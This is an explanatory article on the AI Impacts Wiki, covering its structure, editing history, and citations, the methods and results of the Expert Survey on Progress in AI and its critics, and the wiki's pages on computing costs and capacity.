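# The AI Impacts Wiki: a reference on AI forecasting and AI risk

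## What the wiki is, how it is organised and who uses it

The AI Impacts Wiki is a public collection of reference pages about the future of artificial intelligence. It is written and hosted by AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, that Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded in 2014. AI Impacts says it is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The group is best known for the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which it asks AI researchers when machines will match people and how well or badly that will go. The wiki holds write-ups of these surveys, data on computer hardware and past technologies, and pages on whether AI could cause human extinction.

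On the wiki's page about itself, AI Impacts says the wiki aims to document what people know so far about "decision-relevant" questions, those whose answers bear on choices people face now. It is meant for researchers whose work relates to AI, philanthropists who fund such research, and policymakers whose decisions may depend on what they expect from AI. Each page takes one question or one body of evidence, sets out the evidence and tries to reach a reasonable view. The group intended to revise the pages continuously as disagreements came up, and to name those disagreements on the page. Readers can check how far it has done so in the wiki's edit record.

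On the About page of its main website, AI Impacts justifies the project by describing public discussion of these matters as "highly fragmented and of limited credibility" (the wiki uses the milder phrase "mixed credibility"). Its example questions include when human-level AI will arrive, how much warning people will get before disruptive change, what the economic effects will be, which technical paths are plausible, what goals such systems would tend to pursue, and whether anything done today affects the long run.

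### From website to wiki

AI Impacts used the wiki's format before it adopted wiki software. In its mission statement, AI Impacts traces the project to an earlier effort built on structured arguments and iterative discussion. Its founders turned to AI risk when they realised how little anyone had researched or documented the subject. At the same time, they replaced the structured arguments, which they found fragile, with what they called a "knowledge web". In practice, this meant topic pages on aiimpacts.org that staff could update.

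Stewart and Grace (2022) announced the change to a wiki format in an update dated 22 December 2022, which linked to a preview. They explained that the pages had always worked more or less like a wiki, and hoped that readers of an actual wiki would know to treat the pages differently from blog posts. They also hoped it would be easier to navigate and easier for researchers to update. A commenter connected with the prediction-market site Manifold questioned the direction, saying that most public wiki software seemed to be at least ten years old and that LessWrong, the forum where the update appeared, had itself moved away from an internal wiki.

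AI Impacts grew from two full-time staff to seven during 2022, hiring from more than 250 applicants, and had six interns over the summer. But Stewart and Grace estimated that the group had only about $662,000, enough for five to eight months, and asked for another $395,000 to $895,000 to cover 2023.

In its newsletter for January to March 2023, AI Impacts (2023) reported that all its research pages were now on the wiki and repeated the reasoning, describing them as "updatable reference pages organized by topic". The blog moved to Substack in the same quarter, so the group had a blog for posts tied to a date and a wiki for standing pages. AI Impacts kept the old pages. An old page may have a notice at the top that it is out of date, with a link to the wiki version, as the old list of citations does.

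### How the pages fit together

The wiki runs on DokuWiki, an open-source program that stores each page as a text file in folders called namespaces. A page's address is its path through those folders. For example, the page for the 2023 expert survey is in the top-level namespace `ai_timelines`, in a subfolder for predictions of human-level AI, which has its own subfolder for timeline surveys.

Most readers come in through the start page. There AI Impacts lists four high-level questions, each linked to a page or group of pages:

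- whether AI is an existential risk to humanity
- when AI systems with all the capacities of humans will arrive
- how rapid AI development is likely to be near human level
- how wide the range of human performance is

The eleven featured pages below them include the 2023 survey, a list of fiction relevant to AI futurism, a page on how long mathematical conjectures took to resolve, and a comparison of natural and engineered flight. AI Impacts illustrates the comparison with a monarch butterfly, which flies further on a kilojoule than any machine the group knows of.

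The sitemap lists the whole collection, which consists of 23 top-level namespaces and two pages outside them, the start page and the list of citations. The table covers only the namespaces readers are most likely to want and a few that show how the wiki is organised.

| Namespace | What it holds |
|---|---|
| `ai_timelines` | Expert surveys and other predictions of human-level AI; hardware estimates; mathematical conjectures; neuron counts and intelligence |
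| `arguments_for_ai_risk` | A list of arguments that AI poses an existential risk, and longer pages on some of them |
| `speed_of_ai_transition` | The range of human performance |
| `power_of_evolution` | Comparisons of evolved designs with engineered ones |
| `responses_to_ai` | Technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue and did not |
| `agency` | What "coherence arguments" imply about how goal-directed advanced AI will be |
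| `research_problems` | The group's list of key questions |
| `featured_articles` | Fourteen pages on assorted subjects, including a glossary and cases of discontinuous technological progress |
| `uncategorized` | A list of current AI capabilities, surveys of experts on levels of AI risk, AI labs' statements on governance, the cognitive capabilities of insects |
| `meta` | Pages about AI Impacts and the wiki |
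| `review` | One page, AI Impacts' review of 2020 |

The wiki's pages are loosely filed, so searching often works better than browsing the folders. Two namespaces, `takeoff_speed` and `speed_of_ai_transition`, have names that cover much the same subject. A page collecting expert surveys about AI risk is in `uncategorized`, apart from AI Impacts' own survey, which also covers risk. Only six of the fourteen pages in the `featured_articles` folder are featured on the start page.

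A typical research page has a more predictable order. It starts with the title, the dates of publication and last update, and a short summary containing the answer, followed by a section headed "Details" with the working, and notes with the sources. For example, the page on how much computing capacity existed in AI chips in early 2023 has a one-sentence summary that gives the result and names the inputs (market size, price-performance, hardware lifespan, the size of Google's data centres). Pages that collect cases are laid out differently. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is mostly a table with columns for the technology, the key actors, the value they gave up, the period and an explanation. Its entry for geoengineering lists the value given up as one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century.

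Some pages still contain code that very likely came from the old website. The source text of a page on AI risk, for example, has blocks of raw HTML with footnote markup. Visitors don't see this code, but it makes the page harder to edit, and AI Impacts moved to the wiki partly to make updating easier.

### Who can edit, and what the software records

According to the site's guide, AI Impacts allows only its own staff and a small set of colleagues to edit the wiki, and anyone who would like to join them can contact Grace. Others can view a page's source and send corrections through a feedback form. Unless otherwise noted on a page, AI Impacts releases the wiki's content under CC0, a licence that waives copyright, so anyone can reuse it.

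According to the same guide, editors can write in DokuWiki's markup or in Markdown, so they can bring in text from Google Docs. They can also typeset mathematics, but not inside Markdown blocks. Anyone who wants to use a page in a paper can add an export command to the end of its address to download a zip file containing the page as a LaTeX document and its images.

The revision history is more useful to most readers. DokuWiki stores earlier versions of each page with the time and author of each change, and keeps them even after somebody deletes the page. For example, the collection of unpursued technologies moved from a folder named for "resisted technological temptations" to one named for "technological inevitability". The old link now leads to a message that the page no longer exists, where AI Impacts' software offers the old revisions. So a citation of the wiki can break when an editor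 reorganises a folder, but a reader can usually recover the text.

The wiki's edit history is less complete for names than for dates. The AI Impacts footer on the geoengineering page in that collection dates the last change to 12 October 2023, but gives an IP address instead of a user name. Given the editing rules, the editor was probably a staff member who had not logged in.

### How current the wiki is

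DokuWiki also keeps a list of the latest change to each page on a site. On AI Impacts' list in late October 2026, the newest edit by a named person was from 29 July 2025, when Grace added a clarification to the page on the 2023 survey. Before that, Harlan Stewart edited two pages on 10 December 2024. Grace adjusted the wording of several risk pages in September 2024, and in August 2024 she and Nathan Young worked on the list of arguments for existential risk and its pictures. These pages are all in four namespaces: `ai_timelines`, `uncategorized`, `arguments_for_ai_risk` and `will_superhuman_ai_be_created`. For the other nineteen, the list shows no edit by a named person since at least the start of August 2024.

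Three newer entries, from 22 and 23 October 2026, have no person's name attached. DokuWiki labels them "external edits", meaning that a page file changed on the server without anyone using the wiki's editor. One entry created a page on the energy efficiency of The Spirit of Butt's Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic. Another did not change the size of a page on the range of human intelligence. The third records that a page of nearly 19 kilobytes, on how long AI took to cross the human performance range in chess, was removed at an unknown date. These changes look more like files being moved or restored than like research, and the chess page may have been removed by accident.

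The "last updated" line printed on a page is a weak guide to any of this, because editors type it by hand. Three pages show how it can differ from the record:

- The list of citations bears the date 25 January 2024, while AI Impacts' edit feed has a change on 30 May 2024. That change fixed the italics on one entry and added blank lines, so the printed date is still fair to the content.
- The page on computing capacity has "last updated 3 April 2023" under its title. AI Impacts' feed shows that Stewart added a warning on 10 December 2024: the analysis had ignored the difference between typical and maximum performance, and its figures probably reflect the maximum. Here the printed date hides a change that matters.
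- The list of state-of-the-art AI capabilities bears the date 24 January 2024. Stewart edited this one in December 2024 too, but only to insert a note, invisible to ordinary readers, with ten things to add "if someone wants to update it at some point". They include OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and its video generator Sora. Nobody has edited the page since.

The last of these is the most telling because an editor knew that the page was out of date and roughly what it lacked, but did not have the time or the mandate to fix it. A reader in late 2026 who takes the page as a description of what AI can do will be badly wrong.

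Staffing explains much of why the wiki is not kept up to date. Its page about the group, last changed in October 2023, still lists four full-time staff: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger. The main site's About page now lists all four as past contributors, alongside one current researcher, Grace, and two people in support roles. Continuously revising two dozen folders of reference pages was ambitious for a staff of seven, and it is hardly possible for a single researcher who also runs a large survey.

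AI Impacts is still active, but it publishes less than it used to, and mostly outside the wiki. Its blog carried eleven posts between May and December 2024, then nothing until the end of October 2025, when Grace (2025) answered common questions about the survey's methods. In *AI*, which she reposted from her personal blog in April, Grace (2026) argued that AI is worrying because it brings an abundance of inexpensive thinking and many new agents with unknown values at the same time. Grace has led the survey four times, most recently in 2024, but the wiki's change list since August 2024 includes no new page for that round.

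### Who cites it, and for what

AI Impacts (2016) keeps what it calls a non-exhaustive list of places that have cited its work. The list has 69 entries, including a few articles that appear under two headings. Forty-eight entries cite the group's surveys (23 for the 2016 survey, 16 for 2022 and nine for 2023). Most of these are press stories, and the nine for 2023 include *TIME*, *Vox*, *New Scientist* and *Nature Briefing*. Others are policy documents, including a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI that cites the 2022 survey and a European Parliament study that cites the 2016 survey. Another five entries concern Grace's essay on slowing down AI, a talk she gave, and interviews with the group's researchers.

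The other 16 entries are the closest to the wiki's purpose. They include Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, listed under the pages on computing power and the brain; a 2022 paper on AI and compute from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, under the pages on the cost of computing; and Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, under expert predictions. These are serious uses by people who needed a number or a dataset. But all 16 date from 2022 or earlier, before AI Impacts had finished moving its research pages to the wiki, so they are evidence that people used the old website's reference pages. The list contains no clear case of anyone citing a topic page on the wiki itself.

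More recent work fits the same pattern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts' views on catastrophic risk, cites the AI Impacts survey as the largest of its kind but does not cite the wiki. It describes the AI Impacts survey as covering authors at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, whereas the wiki's page on the 2023 round lists six publication venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the journal version of the survey. It also cites a topic page on whether optimistic experts bias forecasts, but at the old aiimpacts.org address, with an access date of February 2026, three years after the move.

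Longterm Wiki, another reference site on AI safety, links to the wiki's page that collects surveys of experts on AI risk. Grace's 2025 post on methods links to the wiki for the 2022 survey, but to the research paper for the 2016 survey. The wiki's best-established role at present is probably to provide details of work that the group wrote up nowhere else.

When other websites link to AI Impacts, it is usually about the survey, and not always favourably. The About page on the main site displays 36 automatic notices from websites that linked to it, and 28 of them come from a single *Scientific American* article, "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks", and copies of it on other sites, some translated.

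### Following one number back

The old citations page on aiimpacts.org has 32 entries, none later than 2017, under a notice linking to the wiki. The wiki version has more than twice as many, and it replaces five of the old entries on the 2016 survey, including a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, with five others. According to the edit feed, the last change was made in May 2024 and was cosmetic, so the list effectively stops in January 2024.

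The entries for the 2023 survey include a *Business Insider* story whose headline puts the chance of AI making humans extinct at 5%, based on "2,700 AI researchers". AI Impacts explains where the 2,700 comes from on the survey's page, which is listed under the featured pages on the wiki's start page. It found email addresses for 20,066 authors, of which 18,459 worked after messages to 1,607 failed. Responses came from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses.

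The page's revision history shows that until July 2025 the text gave 2,778 responses without defining a response. Grace's edit that month specified that the figure counts anyone who answered at least one question, and that the 95% whom the survey software marked as "finished" were apparently those who had seen the last question, whether or not they answered it. The 5% figure is therefore based on answers from at most 2,778 researchers, and the exact number is the count of people who answered that particular question.

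## The surveys of AI researchers

The wiki has a page for each of the first three ESPAI rounds, from 2016, 2022 and 2023. The latest of these, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives the wording of the main questions, the number of people who answered each one and the spread of their answers. It links to the full questionnaire, the anonymised responses and a record of what changed between rounds. Other pages collect surveys run by other people. One covers expert surveys of AI risk, another covers surveys about AI timelines, and a third, by Zach Stein-Perlman, covers polls of the American public.

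Grace, Stewart and colleagues also released the 2023 results in a 2024 preprint, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, covering the 2022 round as well. The wiki page has at least one copying error, so it is worth checking against the paper. For the question of whether users in 2028 will be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices, the wiki puts "very unlikely" at 5%, which makes the five answers add up to only 80%. The journal version has 26%.

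### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Of those it could reach by email, 2,778 (15%) responded. For the smaller 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 people (17%) responded.

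Before the main mailing, AI Impacts tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 authors and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, including the other group. It also sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views about risk would not affect whether they took part.

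Most respondents saw only part of the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes. Each person got four of 39 tasks to forecast, for example, and one of three versions of a question about human extinction. AI Impacts assigned these at random, which kept the survey short and tested whether wording changed the answers.

The survey split the main timing question in the same way. It asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concern feasibility, not adoption, so a job counts as automatable even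 if employers keep hiring humans to do it.

### From three answers to one curve

Everyone who got a timing question gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half got the "fixed-probabilities" version and gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the "fixed-years" version and gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years, or of FAOL within 10, 20 and 50 years. The difference between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and AI Impacts kept it so the surveys would stay comparable.

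The analysts then turned each person's three points into a full curve, showing the probability that the milestone has arrived by any given year. They used a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers (shape and scale). If a person gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the times t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software picks the curve F that makes this sum as small as possible:

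(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

The group's forecast for each year is the plain average of everyone's curves in that year.

In an example with invented numbers, respondent B gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 closely fits these answers, giving about 10%, 50% and 88%. Respondent A expects HLMI much sooner, and respondent C much later.

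| Years from now | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 24% | 1% | 28% |
| 20 | 91% | 50% | 3% | 48% |
| 40 | 100% | 81% | 10% | 64% |
| 80 | 100% | 98% | 29% | 76% |

The average passes 50% after about 22 years, and a headline would report that number. But respondent C's answer keeps the average below 80% until about year 105. Real respondents can have an even stronger effect. In 2023, AI Impacts entered an answer of "never" as 100 million years.

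### What the researchers answered

The table lists the years in which the averaged curve reaches a 10% and a 50% chance, as reported in Grace and colleagues' preprint.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

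The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years over about the next 14 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The wider set of venues doesn't seem to explain the jump, since authors from the two original conferences answered much like the rest. Expected dates for the 32 individual tasks in both rounds moved far less, by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

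On extinction, AI Impacts asked each person one of three questions:

- the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (median 5%, mean 16.2%)
- the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes it (median 10%, mean 19.4%)
- the probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%, mean 14.4%)

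The medians for the first two questions were unchanged from 2022, when AI Impacts had not yet asked the third. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered each question, so no individual was being inconsistent, but the gap suggests that wording alone can change these medians by a factor of two.

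Every respondent also assigned probabilities, adding up to 100%, to five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5% in both rounds, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. For the next five years, 38% preferred faster AI progress, 35% preferred slower progress and 27% preferred the current speed. The share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 70%.

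### Tasks or occupations

The strangest result is the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL, which was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in every round. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to differences between the two sets of questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who got the FAOL question had first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. In the preprint, they added that some people may have read FAOL as requiring adoption, despite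 the instruction, or may have thought of physical work only when the question was about occupations.

If the two questions do describe the same event, the gap is a very large framing effect. Within each question, answers also depended on whether the survey fixed the probabilities or the years. People who got the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who got the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. AI Impacts combines the two versions with equal weight because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

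The 2047 and 2116 dates both depend heavily on how AI Impacts asked the questions. Changes between rounds are probably more informative, because the wording stayed nearly the same. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later.

### The criticisms and Grace's reply

Grace's *FAQ*, an October 2025 blog post on methods, covers the main objections to the survey. Some of her answers are much stronger than others.

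In 2022, only 149 and 162 of the 738 respondents answered the two extinction questions. Grace explains that this is because the survey assigned questions at random, though some readers concluded that most people had refused to answer. In 2023, respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, at least 95% answered some version of each type of question that mentioned extinction, and 95% reached the end of the survey. Grace calculates that the medians would still be 5% in the worst case, where everyone who left or skipped questions was among the least worried.

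That settles the question of drop-out for 2023. The argument is weaker for 2022, because Grace and colleagues report in the journal version that only 73% of respondents finished that year. Drop-out could therefore have affected the 2022 results and any comparisons with them.

**Non-response bias** is the harder problem, because 85% of the people with working addresses never answered. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (*Scientific American*, early 2024), Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had read the questions and declined to take part because many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected the survey would attract more junior people. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out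 the main AI ethics conferences.

Mitchell was right about who responds. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list. But those who did take part gave similar answers to the rest, with 59% giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among respondents with 20 or more years in their field.

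Grace argues that an excess of worried researchers among the respondents can't explain the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5% among people who had given the subject little or very little thought.

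In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), AI Impacts' co-founder Paul Christiano considered what would follow if worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. The roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of something like extinction would then represent only about 20% of the field. A smaller bias would change the 5% median. Since 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, the true median would fall below 5% if such people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

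Grace's evidence makes a large bias of this kind unlikely, but it can't rule out a modest one, and she concedes that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. A commenter in the same thread as Christiano had made a similar proposal, to pay a random sample of about 4,000 people $100 each.

Kestin and Soares (2026) point out in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that people who choose to become AI researchers may be inclined to see less danger in AI, which would lower the surveys' estimates of the risk even if everyone surveyed responded.

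Dietterich also objected that some questions tell people to assume HLMI will be built. The question about long-run effects does, but the three extinction questions do not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specifies how extinction would happen. Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, because the questions combine it with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and there is some evidence that the share is low. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate the survey's findings.

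Critics quoted in *Scientific American* also noted that some of AI Impacts' money comes from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk from AI seriously. Grace answers that money for this work is easy to find, and that much of it is used to pay respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a fair reply to the charge of slanting the results, but it is less relevant to Dietterich's complaint, which was about the questions AI Impacts chooses to ask.

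Some people may write 5% when they mean a far smaller probability. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when the question came with examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would naturally round to 0% or 1%. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. She also points out that people who had thought a lot about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers than those who hadn't (a median of 9% against 5% in the preprint).

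She is probably right that few people typed the wrong number. A reader responding to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* made a different objection, that researchers will give a survey a number that doesn't represent any probability they actually hold. The *FAQ* doesn't really answer this objection, and the size of the framing effects supports it.

Grace mostly agrees with critics who call the forecasts unreliable. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and Grace writes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far wrong. She still defends the survey because the answers disprove what people used to say, that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she would rather they use the guesses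 of thousands of informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

In December 2024, AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 timing data. It uses the same answers but makes four changes to how they are processed and presented.

First, Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three of a respondent's points exactly. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and the old method sometimes fitted the curve to only two of them. For example, one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Replacing the curves hardly changed the group forecast.

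Second, he took the median of everyone's curves in each year instead of the average. In the invented example above, the median is respondent B's curve, which reaches 80% in just under 40 years, while the average takes about 105 years. In the real data, too, the median starts below the average and later overtakes it, because a few very early or very late forecasts have little effect on the median. This choice changes the numbers a lot, but Adamczewski says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

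Third, he combined HLMI and FAOL into one forecast with equal weight because he considered them two framings of one question. He also combined them because articles that reported either forecast usually gave only HLMI, the earlier date. Of 20 articles citing the preprint, six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and 13 gave neither.

| Forecast | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
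| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's combined forecast | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Fourth, he showed how much respondents disagree. The narrow band around the curve in earlier charts showed only how precisely AI Impacts had measured the average, though a casual reader could take it for the range of opinion. Adamczewski instead shaded the middle half of the individual forecasts. For automation by 2048, those range from a 1% chance to a 60% chance.

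This last change is the clearest improvement. The combined date of 2073 needs more care, because it averages two groups who gave very different answers, and a different weighting would change it. Adamczewski advises against quoting a single 50% year, and prefers to say that experts think full automation is unlikely by 2048 (20%) and probable by 2103 (80%). He also published his code, whereas the earlier analysis required running parts of several notebooks by hand in an undocumented order. AI Impacts plans to use the new code for future rounds, although the 2025 journal version still has the gamma curves, the averages and the two separate forecasts.

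### The 2023 forecasts at the end of 2026

The newest answers in the journal paper are from October 2023. AI Impacts does not appear to have published the results of the 2024 round. Grace wrote on 30 July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to a forum question from AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Three months later, her *FAQ* still listed them as "coming soon!"

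Surveys by other groups give mixed results on risk. Grace and colleagues call their results broadly in line with earlier ones, which slightly overstates the agreement. In a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%. Karger's group asked in 2022 about extinction from AI by 2100, and got medians of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests. Part of the difference may be because Karger's group asked only about extinction.

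The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has a newer comparison of timelines. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

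The second date matches the ESPAI's date for HLMI by coincidence. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labour. HLMI also includes physical work, and machines must be cheaper than people. AGI is the easier milestone in these respects, although it also has to be commercially available and to convince most of the panel.

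The institute's dates also leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. So the 2026 panel was, if anything, more cautious about a mostly easier milestone than the ESPAI's respondents were about HLMI in 2023. This doesn't show that experts have become more cautious since then, because both the respondents and the questions were different. The 2024 round would be a better test, since Grace has kept the questions almost identical between rounds.

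## The pages on hardware, AI performance and past technologies

The wiki's other data pages hold measurements rather than survey answers, which are opinions and shift with the wording of the questions. These pages cover how fast computing has become cheaper, how often past technologies leapt ahead of their trends, and how long AI took to go from novice to expert at tasks it has already mastered. A forecaster can extend a trend, such as the falling price of computing, into the future. Where there is no trend, a forecaster can start from a base rate (how often something happened in comparable past cases) and adjust it for how AI differs. AI Impacts did most of this work between 2014 and 2020.

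### The price of computing

If human-level AI needs a certain amount of computing power, the price of that power affects when somebody can afford to build it. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four datasets and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years. Some of the data are in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and some in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second, the kind of arithmetic that AI systems mostly do).

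The four datasets are not fully independent. Two build on figures from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts suspected that the other two draw on similar sources. One dataset is a Wikipedia table that AI Impacts called "dubious" after trying for half an hour to confirm its 2015 price without success. For the long-run trend in FLOPS, AI Impacts relied instead on a 2008 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, because the Wikipedia table had only two entries from before 1990.

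AI Impacts later added that progress had slowed. Its *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) covers only GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI work, and gives three very different price trends depending on the type of arithmetic. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published GPU estimates in 2022.

| What the analysts measured | Years for a tenfold gain per dollar |
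|---|---|
| MIPS, 1940s to 2014 | about 5 |
| FLOPS, long run | 7.7 |
| MIPS or FLOPS, roughly 1990 to 2015 | about 4 |
| Cheapest hardware, single-precision FLOPS, 2011 to 2017 | 10 to 16 |
| GPUs, single precision (AI Impacts, 2020) | 17 |
| GPUs, half precision (AI Impacts, 2020) | 10 |
| GPUs, half-precision multiply-and-add (AI Impacts, 2020) | 5 |
| All GPUs in the dataset (Epoch AI, 2022) | 8.2 |
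| Machine-learning GPUs (Epoch AI, 2022) | 6.9 |

Computing becomes a hundred times cheaper over a decade if the gain is tenfold every five years, but only about four times cheaper if it is tenfold every 17 years. The five-year figure is probably the most relevant to AI, because neural networks spend most of their time on low-precision multiplying and adding, but a forecaster could also choose the single-precision figure without misreading the page.

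### How much computing there is

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates the world total for GPUs and for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. For each past year, AI Impacts multiplied the money spent on GPUs by the computing power a dollar bought and by the share of those chips still working, then added up the years to get 3.95 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for GPUs. Including TPUs brought the total to 3.98 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10²¹ to 7.77 × 10²¹.

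Some of these inputs are weak. The spending figures come from consulting firms whose methods are behind paywalls. The central estimate of a chip's lifespan is six years, based on anecdotes. The lower bound uses three years, based on a study of one supercomputer. AI Impacts also had to assume that Google's seven data centres with TPUs all hold the same number of them, but this barely affects the total, because TPUs make up less than 1% of it.

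As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training Google's PaLM language model over 64 days would have used about 0.01% of the world's computing capacity, which it found plausible. The check is loose because it divides the operations PaLM's training actually took by a capacity figure that, according to the 2024 warning on the page, probably reflects maximum performance.

The wiki's total is now far out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of AI chips from all major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about 36-fold over three years. It estimates that the capacity of NVIDIA's chips alone has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Neither rate applies directly to the wiki's total, because AI Impacts counted all GPUs, including those in ordinary computers, while Epoch AI counts only AI chips.

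Growth of 3.3-fold a year is also much faster than any price trend in the table. At Epoch AI's 2022 rate for all GPUs, a dollar buys only about a third more computing each year, so most of the growth must come from companies spending more on chips. Someone who extrapolated from the wiki's price pages alone would therefore have badly underestimated how much computing AI developers have now.

### Comparing computers with the brain

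To predict the date of human-level AI from a hardware trend, a forecaster needs to know how much computing power is enough, and the human brain is the obvious comparison. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOPS, but AI Impacts hasn't substantially reviewed this literature since 2015. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) draws on consultations with more than 30 experts and uses four methods. One of them, which models how neurons signal and learn, gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPS.

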